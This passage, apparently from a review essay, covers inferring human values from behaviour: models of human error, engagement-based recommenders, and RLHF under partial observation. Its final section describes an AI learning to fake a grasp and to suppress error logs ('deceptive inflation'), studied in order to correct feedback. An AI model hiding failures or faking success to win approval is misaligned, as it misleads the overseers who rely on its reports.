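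The alarming result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Whatever the AI's model and the actions it has observed, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose reward function the AI gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She wants a low number, but she greatly overrates a tiny interval next to 1. The interval is so narrow that her behaviour as a whole barely differs from the model. If the AI's only observation is that she picked 1, it will infer that she likes high numbers. This can happen in theory, but only if the AI happens to see the exact action that she overrates.

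For the reassuring result, Hong and colleagues assume that the probability of each action is "strongly log-concave" in the reward function. Roughly, this means that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Then, on average,

squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where c is larger when a change in the reward function has a sharper effect on how well it explains the behaviour. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

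The snack example meets this condition. If temptation is really 2 and the AI assumes 1.9, it will infer a difference in value of −0.9 instead of −1, which is a small error. If it ignores temptation, it will infer 1, for a squared error of 4. With differences in value limited to between −1 and 1, c is about 0.197 and the divergence is about 0.462, so the bound on the squared error is about 4.7. An AI can therefore stay within the bound and still get the sign wrong. Better models of people will tighten the limit on the error, but the result doesn't show that any particular model is good enough.

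The condition can also fail in examples that aren't very contrived. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Even where the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. They derive an upper limit on the divergence when the AI misjudges a person's discount factor. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is about 667, far too high to be useful.

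Their experiments were more encouraging than these numbers. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI had to infer the pad's position from their flying. Its estimate improved as Hong and colleagues shifted its model of the players from near-perfect play towards a policy that imitated the ten people. They saw no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the estimate.

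Two differences help reconcile this result with Skalse and Abate's finding that a small mistake about discounting can lead to a badly wrong reward function. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, which sets aside the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate study. They also measure errors in the reward function itself, and accept that some new environments would magnify even small errors.

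A bigger problem is knowing whether a model of human error is improving. Hong and colleagues could tell because they knew where the landing pad was. The divergence in their bound also depends on the person's true reward function, which the AI is trying to find.

### When irrationality is informative

Errors can make people easier to understand. If a noisily rational person prefers tea to coffee, how often she chooses coffee by mistake indicates how strong that preference is. Someone who never made mistakes would choose tea every time, however slight her preference.

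*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same effect with more systematic errors. In one simulation, a driver has one of four possible reward functions, which differ in how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars in all four cases, so watching her removes only about 0.3% of the AI's initial uncertainty about her reward function. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, so watching her removes about half of the uncertainty, provided the AI knows how short-sighted she is.

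If the AI doesn't know how a person is irrational, her behaviour can mislead it. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically irrational person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial guess about what she wants. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. An AI that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

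But approximate knowledge often helped a great deal. An AI that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength often still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even modelling the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than modelling none. If this holds for real people, researchers might not need to measure precisely how tempted someone is, as long as they know that temptation affects the person's choices.

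Chan and colleagues explain that they didn't test this on real people because they would have needed to know their subjects' true reward functions, which they could have learned only from what the subjects did or said. If the researchers had misjudged which biases were affecting those choices and reports, the reward functions used to score the AI would have been wrong, and the AI could have scored well by making the same mistake.

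### Detecting a user's bias

An AI that can't measure a user's bias might at least hope to notice that she has one. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that even this can be impossible from her choices alone. In their model, a user repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, and she learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some of them. She sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ therefore seems to succeed with probability

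ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and the user recognises every good meal but also remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. The restaurant will seem good to her 70% of the time, since 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. She will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the restaurant were good 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of user apart, using 10,000 simulated histories of each, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. An observer who also saw how the meals turned out could gradually distinguish them.

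This matters less if the AI needs only the user's ranking. As long as u is greater than v, the distortion leaves the options in the right order, so the restaurant that seems best to her is the best. If v is greater than u, the distortion reverses the order, and the AI can't tell from her choices alone which case she is in.

Some errors fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* relies on this when it infers the tastes of someone still finding out which films she likes. But confirmation bias may not fade. Biechy and colleagues model a user who discounts failures more heavily the surer she is that an option is good, so she can settle on an inferior option and never leave it. Over 1,000 rounds of one simulation, the shortfall from always choosing the best option was 17 times as large for biased users as for unbiased ones.

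An AI could expose this bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user will give up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias will keep returning to it. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two kinds of user well if the AI forced the user to keep choosing the option, and 27 if it waited for the user to choose it. The test works because the AI causes the failures, so it knows that choosing the option in those rounds is a mistake.

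Biechy and colleagues don't recommend doing this to anyone. They consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive and say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They also haven't tested the method on people, who might behave in ways the model doesn't allow for. For example, someone might go back to a restaurant after 16 bad meals because her brother owns it.

The test also doesn't detect every bias. If a user misses some successes but always recognises failures, she sees extra failures just as an unbiased user would, so the AI learns nothing from them. Whether an AI could detect confirmation bias just by watching is still an open question.

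### Whether errors carry over

An AI that has learned about someone in one setting will usually have to act in another. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how well inferred reward functions transfer to new environments. Their system chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, to learn as much as possible from each demonstration. In the environments it can choose from, the loss from acting on the inferred rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. But acting well in a new environment may depend on parts of the reward function that none of the earlier ones revealed, and then some error remains however many demonstrations the system is given.

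Villin and colleagues also consider an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal. The AI ends up doing about as well as the expert, and "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." The same applies if the AI misjudges how random the expert's choices are. Their upper bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 20% mismatch can cause four times as much loss as a 10% mismatch. Matching a good expert may be enough for ordinary robotics, but to do better than the expert, a value learner needs a model of her mistakes that still holds in the new setting.

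Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They called this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb, and so make different errors, in different kinds of task. Shah told Filan that he couldn't say formally what "the same" planner means, because a planner could contain a separate rule for every environment and still count as one planner. In practice, he relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions.

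That is a preference for simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann argued can't separate aims from errors by itself. Here the known rewards have already ruled out the degenerate explanations on the tasks they cover, so the preference is needed only to extend the planner from those tasks to others. Scientists normally generalise this way, and it may well work for similar tasks. It is much less clear that the simplest extension of a model of how someone plays Lunar Lander would describe how she votes.

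Researchers could test some of this by learning people's errors on one kind of task with known goals, such as games played for prizes, and then trying to infer their goals on a very different kind, such as driving to an address known only to the researchers and the driver. None of these experiments did this with real people. Shah and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of random grid, and the ten people in Hong and colleagues' study all played one game. If a model of human error held up across many unrelated tasks, that would be good evidence that it described something general about people.

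Errors measured on tasks with known goals would be weaker evidence about tasks that people can't check, because the lack of feedback probably affects the errors themselves. A player who misjudges gravity in a game crashes and can do better next time, but a voter who misjudges a thirty-year pension reform may never find out that she was wrong. Errors that people have had no chance to correct may be larger than the ones researchers can measure, or of a different kind. An AI that corrected her vote for the errors she makes in games might therefore correct it by too little, or in the wrong direction.

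## Inferring what users value from what they click

Social media platforms infer what people want from their behaviour, which provides plentiful data without anyone having to grade anything. They do this on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes how Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, such as whether a user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

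Users care whether their time on a platform was worth it. The platform can't observe this, because it records only clicks and minutes. A user can judge it better, but even she would have to compare the evening she spent scrolling with the one she would otherwise have had.

### A user in two minds

A party host sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that platforms are in the host's position. They assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so any harm in their model comes from misreading users rather than greed.

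Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 is reflective, and decides whether to visit the platform at all. Four numbers describe a visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, which is how the model represents diminishing returns.
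- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user moves straight on to the next item, whatever system 2 wants.

On average, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items while system 2 is interested and gains v − W from each. Impulse then carries her through another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs her W. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

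Suppose a video is worth 6 to a user while she is interested, and the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere. The platform starts with one feed and tries two changes to it:

| Feed | q | p | Videos she wants | Videos she doesn't want | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 49 |
| More compulsive | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1 |

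The compulsive feed keeps her watching almost four times as long as the original and leaves her much worse off. If p rose past about 0.91, visiting would leave her worse off than staying away, and system 2 would stop her from visiting. If a platform kept raising p, her sessions would therefore grow steadily longer until she suddenly quit.

The platform can't tell from session length which change it has made, since the average is 11 either way. Even a complete record of her session lengths wouldn't help, just as more of the same data doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planners. A session is a random run that depends on q followed by another that depends on p, and swapping q and p leaves the distribution of the total unchanged.

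Longer sessions can mislead a platform even when impulse plays no part, because someone who has to watch six tutorials to learn what one good tutorial could have taught her will stay longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is close to ideal for users if no content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable, but a platform can't tell from engagement alone whether it meets these conditions.

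Kleinberg and colleagues also build a normative assumption into the model, which they state openly, that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. This is easy to accept in the case of someone who stays up until 2 a.m. watching videos she doesn't care about, but less obvious in the case of someone who gets more out of celebrity gossip than out of the documentaries she thinks she ought to like.

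### Evidence that could separate impulse from value

Return visits are one way to tell the feeds apart, because system 2 decides in the model whether a user comes back. Suppose another user's time is worth 1.1 elsewhere instead of 1. The compulsive feed's net value to her is now 2 × 4.9 − 9 × 1.1 = −0.1, so she stays away, while the more interesting feed's is still about 48. If sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit, the platform has probably made its feed more compulsive.

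This assumes that people decide to visit on reflection and correctly predict how the visit will go. Someone who opens an app out of habit, or follows a link from a friend, may do neither. The assumption matters because companies already pay close attention to return visits. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, writes that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement to increase it. Cunningham also reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently have substantially higher long-run retention than people with chronological ones. These results suggest that engagement ranking serves users fairly well if people return because they value the visits on reflection. The evidence is much weaker if they return partly out of habit.

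Choices that people make in advance offer another kind of evidence. A platform could insert a suggested break into the feed and see who leaves. Users who are still interested will probably carry on, while those watching on impulse have a chance to stop. It is also a warning sign if more users choose to add breaks as the platform increases engagement. This evidence is useful only if breaks prompt deliberate (system 2) thinking, and if people judge what they value better when planning ahead than in the moment.

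People's choices don't always show what they value. One of the researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) once ordered a DVD of "Lawrence of Arabia", a film nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later. Perhaps the researcher kept choosing more tempting films, or liked the idea of having seen it more than the idea of watching it.

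The platform could also ask people how satisfied they were with a session. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that a little may be enough to reveal which kind of feed a platform has. In the example above, a 20-video session leaves the user better off by 92.5 on average on the more interesting feed and worse off by 6.5 on the compulsive one. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, impulse is probably causing the extra time. But the platform must assume that system 2 answers the survey.

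### Raising utility without measuring it

Some researchers have tried to do without a measure of value. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) consider a platform that recommends two items at a time. Popular items have moderate value for everyone, while niche items have high value for a few people and negative value for the rest. If those few are rare enough, a platform that maximizes how often users pick something will always show two popular items, so it will never learn who would have loved the niche ones.

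Their alternative begins with one popular item and one niche item, then switches to two popular items if the user's choices suggest that she isn't in the minority who love niche items. For a platform with a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. Nearly all of the gain in utility goes to that minority.

These figures come from a model in which everyone picks the option that is worth most to them. Under that assumption, the platform only needs to learn what people like, and offering more variety helps it do so. If people give in to temptation, a platform using the same method could instead learn what tempts each of them most. Besbes and colleagues have therefore shown how to raise utility without measuring it, but only for cases where people's choices reveal it.

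Anwar and colleagues do allow for temptation, by giving each item an "enrichment" value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value. The user's choices and ratings each depend on a weighted average of the two. Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 2, and a gossip clip has the reverse. If enrichment has a weight of 40% in her choices, the documentary scores 5.2 and the clip 6.8, so she watches the clip. If it has a weight of 80% in her ratings, she rates the documentary 8.4 and the clip 3.6. A platform with enough data on both choices and ratings could try to infer the enrichment values.

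But one could swap the labels "enrichment" and "temptation", adjust the weights to match, and predict exactly the same choices and ratings. Anwar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do, because people usually reflect more when they rate something. That is plausible, but the system relies on this assumption to determine which of the two quantities to pursue. Their recommender outperformed others that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. MovieLens has no separate measure of enrichment, so it can't confirm the assumption.

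### What it costs a user to steer the feed

Users can also try to teach a feed what they want by ignoring some of its recommendations. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worthwhile. In the model, the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, system 1 determines for how long, and the algorithm is designed to maximise total engagement time.

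Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works. A calm recommendation is worth 10 to her. Her favourite singer is distracting, so a recommendation of his songs is worth only 8, but it holds her attention for twice as long. The algorithm prefers the singer. To change its mind, she has to turn down something worth 8 now in order to get something worth 10 later. If most other users' behaviour favours the singer, so that an occasional refusal isn't enough, this pays only if the number of recommendations she effectively plans ahead is more than

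10 / (10 − 8) = 5

If the singer were worth 9 to her, she would have to plan more than 10 ahead. Someone who plans less far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending him.

A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a nuisance. If each press reduces her payoff by 1, the threshold in the first case falls from 5 to 3.5. Platforms could therefore reduce the burden on users quite easily, if they responded to the button.

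Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. A real platform would have to infer those strategies, and steering makes clicks harder to interpret. The woman refuses songs that she values at 8, so a platform that didn't account for steering would conclude from her refusals that she dislikes the singer.

### What users say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested how closely Twitter's ranking matched its users' stated preferences. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

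Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). So engagement was some guide to what people said they wanted, but it seems to have failed modestly on political tweets.

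Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted out of their roughly 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. An earlier study of Facebook had found that stated preferences reduced favouritism towards people's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate, in which case an algorithm that served people's considered preferences would preserve it. Nobody used the third feed, and a platform choosing from millions of tweets might have found civil ones from the other side that people wanted to read.

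In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at broader values on the same platform, by then renamed X. In autumn 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American users, used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as caring or tradition, and compared these with the values the users said they held. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

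The mismatch may be partly due to which behaviour the algorithm counts. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied to matched much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply in order to argue. According to a source that Epstein and colleagues cite, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If arguing leads the algorithm to show people more posts they want to argue with, the mismatch could grow, though Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this causally, and their engagement data came from only 149 people. Still, a platform might improve its inferences considerably by treating a reply as weaker evidence of approval than a like.

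### Whether a survey can be the answer key

All of these comparisons use what people say as the standard for judging what they do. Some platforms have begun to do the same. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen users how well a video they had just seen matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules classified a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking system increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ones by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

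This is good evidence that surveys contain information that the earlier rules missed. It also suggests that platforms don't always have to choose between satisfaction and engagement. But the survey supplied both the training data and one of the tests. A video can also match someone's interests perfectly without being a good use of their time.

In *Retentive Relevance*, another group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) compared three survey questions across 18 countries. The questions asked whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth her time, and how likely she was to return for more like it. The group tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day. Without any survey, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding the answers about returning raised this to 83%, while adding the answers about worth left it at 78%.

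"Worth your time" may be a poor question, or it may measure something real that has little to do with whether people come back, as one would expect if habit brings them back to things they don't value. Its answers weren't just noise, since they had a correlation of 0.63 with the answers about returning. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it judged the questions against behaviour. Platforms turned to surveys because behaviour can mislead, and a company that keeps only the survey questions that best predict behaviour may recreate that problem. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day visits and a 14-day ranking test don't establish longer-run value to users.

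Surveys also have errors, because people may give the answer that makes them look good. To reduce this, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young Americans to design a news feed for an invented person rather than for themselves. The participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising feed did, and found the result more satisfying. But Kim and colleagues had deliberately recruited people whose stated and actual choices differed, and none of them had to use the feed in their daily lives. People may also choose more serious news for a stranger than they would want to read themselves after work.

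Asking about one video at a time causes a different problem. A user might truthfully say that each of 20 videos was worth three minutes and still regret the hour. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers instead asked people about their values in general and used each person's answers to re-rank posts from that person's feed. This avoids asking about every post, but someone then has to decide which posts express which values.

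A survey answer is therefore best treated as another fallible signal, but it can still correct inferences from behaviour when the two go wrong for different reasons. Suppose someone watches eleven videos but says she meant to watch two, leaves at the first suggested break and reports less satisfaction after longer sessions. It would be unreasonable to insist that she wanted all eleven. An AI that gave her a shorter feed would be acting on her later judgement rather than her impulses, which an AI that only imitated her clicks could not do.

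That later judgement would be much harder to correct. Whether the hour was worth it depends on *W*, the value of what she would otherwise have done, and she may misjudge that even on reflection. Experiments can help by having some people spend the time on something else. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people induced to stay off social media appeared no less happy, and in some cases happier. But these results are averages, and researchers usually measure happiness with another survey.

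## Correcting feedback from people who cannot see what the AI did

People who rate an AI's work may be wrong about what the AI did, so they may praise it for something it didn't do. By contrast, someone who says whether a video was worth her time has at least watched it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the standard example. Evaluators watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that came closer to the goal. The researchers then trained the robot on these choices by reward modelling. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took an evaluator less than an hour. But when the researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to grasp a ball, it learned to hover between the ball and the camera. The hand seemed to be holding the ball on the video, so the evaluators approved.

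*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting an evaluator's feedback in light of what she believes the AI did. If she believed the hand had grasped the ball, her praise would count as evidence that she wants the ball grasped, not that she wants a hand in front of it. The AI would then learn the right goal from her feedback even though its behaviour had fooled her.

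### How partial views distort training

The proposal builds on an earlier analysis of what goes wrong without it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the kind of training that produced the backflip. They assume that the evaluator is noisily rational, except that she compares how good things seem to her, because she can't see how good they are. After seeing an observation *o*, such as a video or a log file, she judges it by

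perceived value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened, B(s | o) is the probability she gives to *s* after seeing *o*, and G(s) is how much she values *s*. Ordinary RLHF ignores her beliefs, so it favours whichever policy looks best to her on average.

In one of their examples, an AI installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. The AI first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to her. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the drivers. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it to −4. The AI can also suppress error messages. If it hides a failure this way, the total is −5, because she dislikes the concealment.

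If the log doesn't mention CUDA, she can't tell whether the AI stopped after the drivers or failed and hid it. Suppose she thinks these equally likely, and that the installation succeeds half the time. A log that doesn't mention CUDA then seems worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 to her, which is better than the −4 of a failure she can see. On average, the AI's options come out as follows:

| What the AI does after installing the drivers | True value | Perceived value |
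|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the AI to hide errors because hiding them looks best to the person giving feedback, even though reporting them is the best policy. To prevent this, she would have to be more than 5/6 sure that a log with no error messages meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call the problem "deceptive inflation", which means that the AI's policy looks better to her than the best policy does, and that she overestimates its results more than she would overestimate the best policy's.

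More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and she is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The AI should stop after installing the drivers, but the silent log would then seem worth only −4.4 to her. Trying to install CUDA and reporting the likely failure is worth −2.5 on average, and she can see that. RLHF therefore trains the AI to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is "overjustification", in which the AI accepts a worse outcome to stop her from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

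They prove that when RLHF selects a suboptimal policy because the evaluator sees only part of what happens, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The AI need not intend to deceive anyone, since training rewards whatever looks good. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which language models led people with little time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

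An AI that knew the evaluator's beliefs could instead look for values that would explain her choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of their installation examples. Ordinary RLHF had picked the wrong policy in all four, but taking the evaluator's beliefs into account produced the best policy in three.

The exception was the case in the table, where the AI kept hiding errors. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks they are equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one kind and subtracting 100 from the other changes none of her choices. An AI that inferred these altered values could have a strong reason to suppress errors. One of the three successes had the same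 ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

### Separating what a person wants from what she thinks happened

In the 2024 analysis, the evaluator assigns a probability to every possible course of events, which no real person does. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in features, which are broad properties such as "the hand has grasped the ball" or "this code has a security hole". A person's values then consist of a reward for each feature, R₁, R₂ and so on. Two formulas use these rewards:

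true value of an outcome = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

feedback on an observation = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

Each λ (lambda) measures how strongly a feature is present in the outcome, and each ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the person believes it is present when she sees the observation. The features, the λs and the εs together make up the belief model. The theory at first assumes that the AI knows this model and that only the rewards are unknown.

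Each formula is a linear map. One map, Λ, turns a list of feature rewards into the true values of all outcomes. The other, E, turns the same list into the person's feedback on all observations. The AI receives the feedback, so it has to run E backwards to find the rewards and then apply Λ.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a child, Alice, who cares about four features of stories: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Each rating gives one equation, and the four equations have a single solution: rule-breaking is worth −2 to her, non-linear storytelling 2, scariness 1 and moral lessons −1. The AI can then predict how much she would enjoy any story whose features it knows.

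Running E backwards isn't always possible. Some changes to the rewards may leave all the feedback exactly as it was, and mathematicians call the set of such changes the kernel of E. If some of these changes would still alter the value of an outcome, the AI can't tell from the feedback what that outcome is worth. The ambiguity is the set of all the differences in outcome values that arise in this way:

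ambiguity = Λ(kernel of E)

A belief model is "complete" if the ambiguity contains only zero, meaning that any change in the person's values that would change the value of some outcome would also change some of her feedback. Lang and Forré prove that a model is complete if the true features of every outcome are a weighted sum of the features she believes are present in various observations. The outcome's value is then the same weighted sum of her ratings of those observations.

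### One camera, then two

The robot hand example needs only two features, "grasped" and "in front, looks grasped". Suppose the evaluator values a grasp at 10 and a hand in front of the ball at 0.

| Camera | What happened | True features (grasped, in front) | Features she believes present | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | The hand grasped the ball | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| Front | The hand stopped in front of the ball | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 |
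| Side | The hand stopped in front of the ball | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

With only the front camera, ordinary training learns that both outcomes are worth 10. An AI with the belief model does better, because it knows that she thought she was looking at a grasp both times. Both ratings give the same equation:

1 × R(grasped) + 0 × R(in front) = 10

A grasp is therefore worth 10, and the AI no longer has any evidence that she likes a hand in front of the ball, or that she dislikes it. The reward for "in front" is multiplied by zero in both equations, so it could be any number. If it were 50, the AI would prefer the fake to a real grasp. An AI might reasonably treat features it knows nothing about as worth 0. That happens to be right here, but it would be badly wrong if the feature were a security hole.

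The side camera supplies the missing equation:

0 × R(grasped) + 1 × R(in front) = 0

Now that the model is complete, it no longer matters that the front camera is misleading. When the evaluator sees a faked grasp on the front camera and gives it a 10, the AI attributes the 10 to the grasp she thought she saw and values the real outcome at 0. The researchers could therefore collect most of their feedback with the front camera and use the side camera only occasionally.

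The side view doesn't have to be clear. Suppose it is so blurred that she thinks a grasp and a fake are equally likely, and she gives a rating of 5. Given that a grasp is worth 10, the AI can solve 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × R(in front) = 5 to find that she values a fake at 0, even though she never clearly saw one.

This works only if the AI knows her beliefs accurately. If she was really 50% sure of a grasp and the AI thinks she was 49% sure, it will make only a small mistake, valuing the fake at about 0.2. But if the picture is so convincing that she is 99% sure, she will give a rating of 9.9. An AI that thinks she was 98% sure will then solve 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × R(in front) = 9.9 and conclude that a fake is worth 5, half as much as a grasp. Lang and colleagues prove, for their version of the theory, that when no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the belief model cause only small errors in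 the inferred values. But their limit on the error grows as the feedback becomes less sensitive to some part of what the person values, as it does here.

Comparisons between clips contain less information than ratings. If the evaluator only compares grasps with fakes, the AI learns that a grasp is worth 10 more than a fake, which fits rewards of 10 and 0 but also 5 and −5, or 30 and 20. Which rewards are right matters if the hand can also stay idle, since an idle hand has neither feature and is worth 0. Faking a grasp is better than staying idle if the rewards are 30 and 20, but worse if they are 5 and −5. In this example, the evaluator could remove the ambiguity by also comparing a fake with an idle hand. In general, Lang and Forré's guarantee for comparisons requires the features to add up to the same total in every outcome and observation, a condition they don't expect realistic systems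 to meet.

### Which mistakes the method can correct

An AI can correctly value something its evaluator misjudged, even if no one points out the mistake to either of them. Lang and Forré show this with an example like the following. Suppose a reviewer values working code at 5 and a security hole at −20. She rates a working program 5 because she doesn't notice its security hole. If she never notices a hole in any program, her ratings will be the same whether she hates holes or loves them. But suppose she notices one in another working program and rates that program −15. The AI can infer that a noticed hole lowers her rating by 20 points, and it can then value the first program at −15 even though she rated it 5.

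This does much more than save people work, but the AI can learn the value of a feature only if the feature affects the person's feedback on some observation. Lang and Forré note that for every bad feature that could ever occur, there must be some observation in which the evaluator believes it is present. If a type of security hole is so subtle that no reviewer ever suspects it, the ratings contain no information about how much reviewers would mind it.

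The AI can learn what an evaluator values even when she mistakenly thinks a feature is present. If she imagines a security hole in a harmless program and marks the program down, the AI learns how much she dislikes security holes just as well as if the hole were real. The observations can therefore be staged. Lang and Forré suggest that they could be simulations made to find out what people think of particular situations.

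The proposal's most ambitious use is to work out how people would value policies they cannot evaluate themselves. No voter can evaluate a thirty-year pension reform, but most people could say how they feel about descriptions of pensioners' incomes and workers' taxes in thirty years. An AI that could forecast those incomes and taxes might then work out how much each voter would value the reform.

The forecast would be the λs in the formula, and nobody could check them for thirty years. The formula also adds up the features separately, so it can't represent someone who minds higher taxes much more when pensioners are already well off, unless that combination is itself a feature. Lang and Forré leave theories without this restriction to future work.

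More fundamentally, the method corrects only mistakes about what happened and takes the person's feature rewards as they are. Someone who reads about the sleuth who never learned that her life's project had failed knows the whole story, so his rating could show the AI how he values an undiscovered failure, and the AI could apply this to failures that nobody has discovered. But a hedonist and someone who values achievement would rate the same life differently, and the AI couldn't use a belief model to determine who is right, because neither of them is mistaken about what happened. For the same reason, the method can't correct the choice of the smoker who accepts a friend's cigarette.

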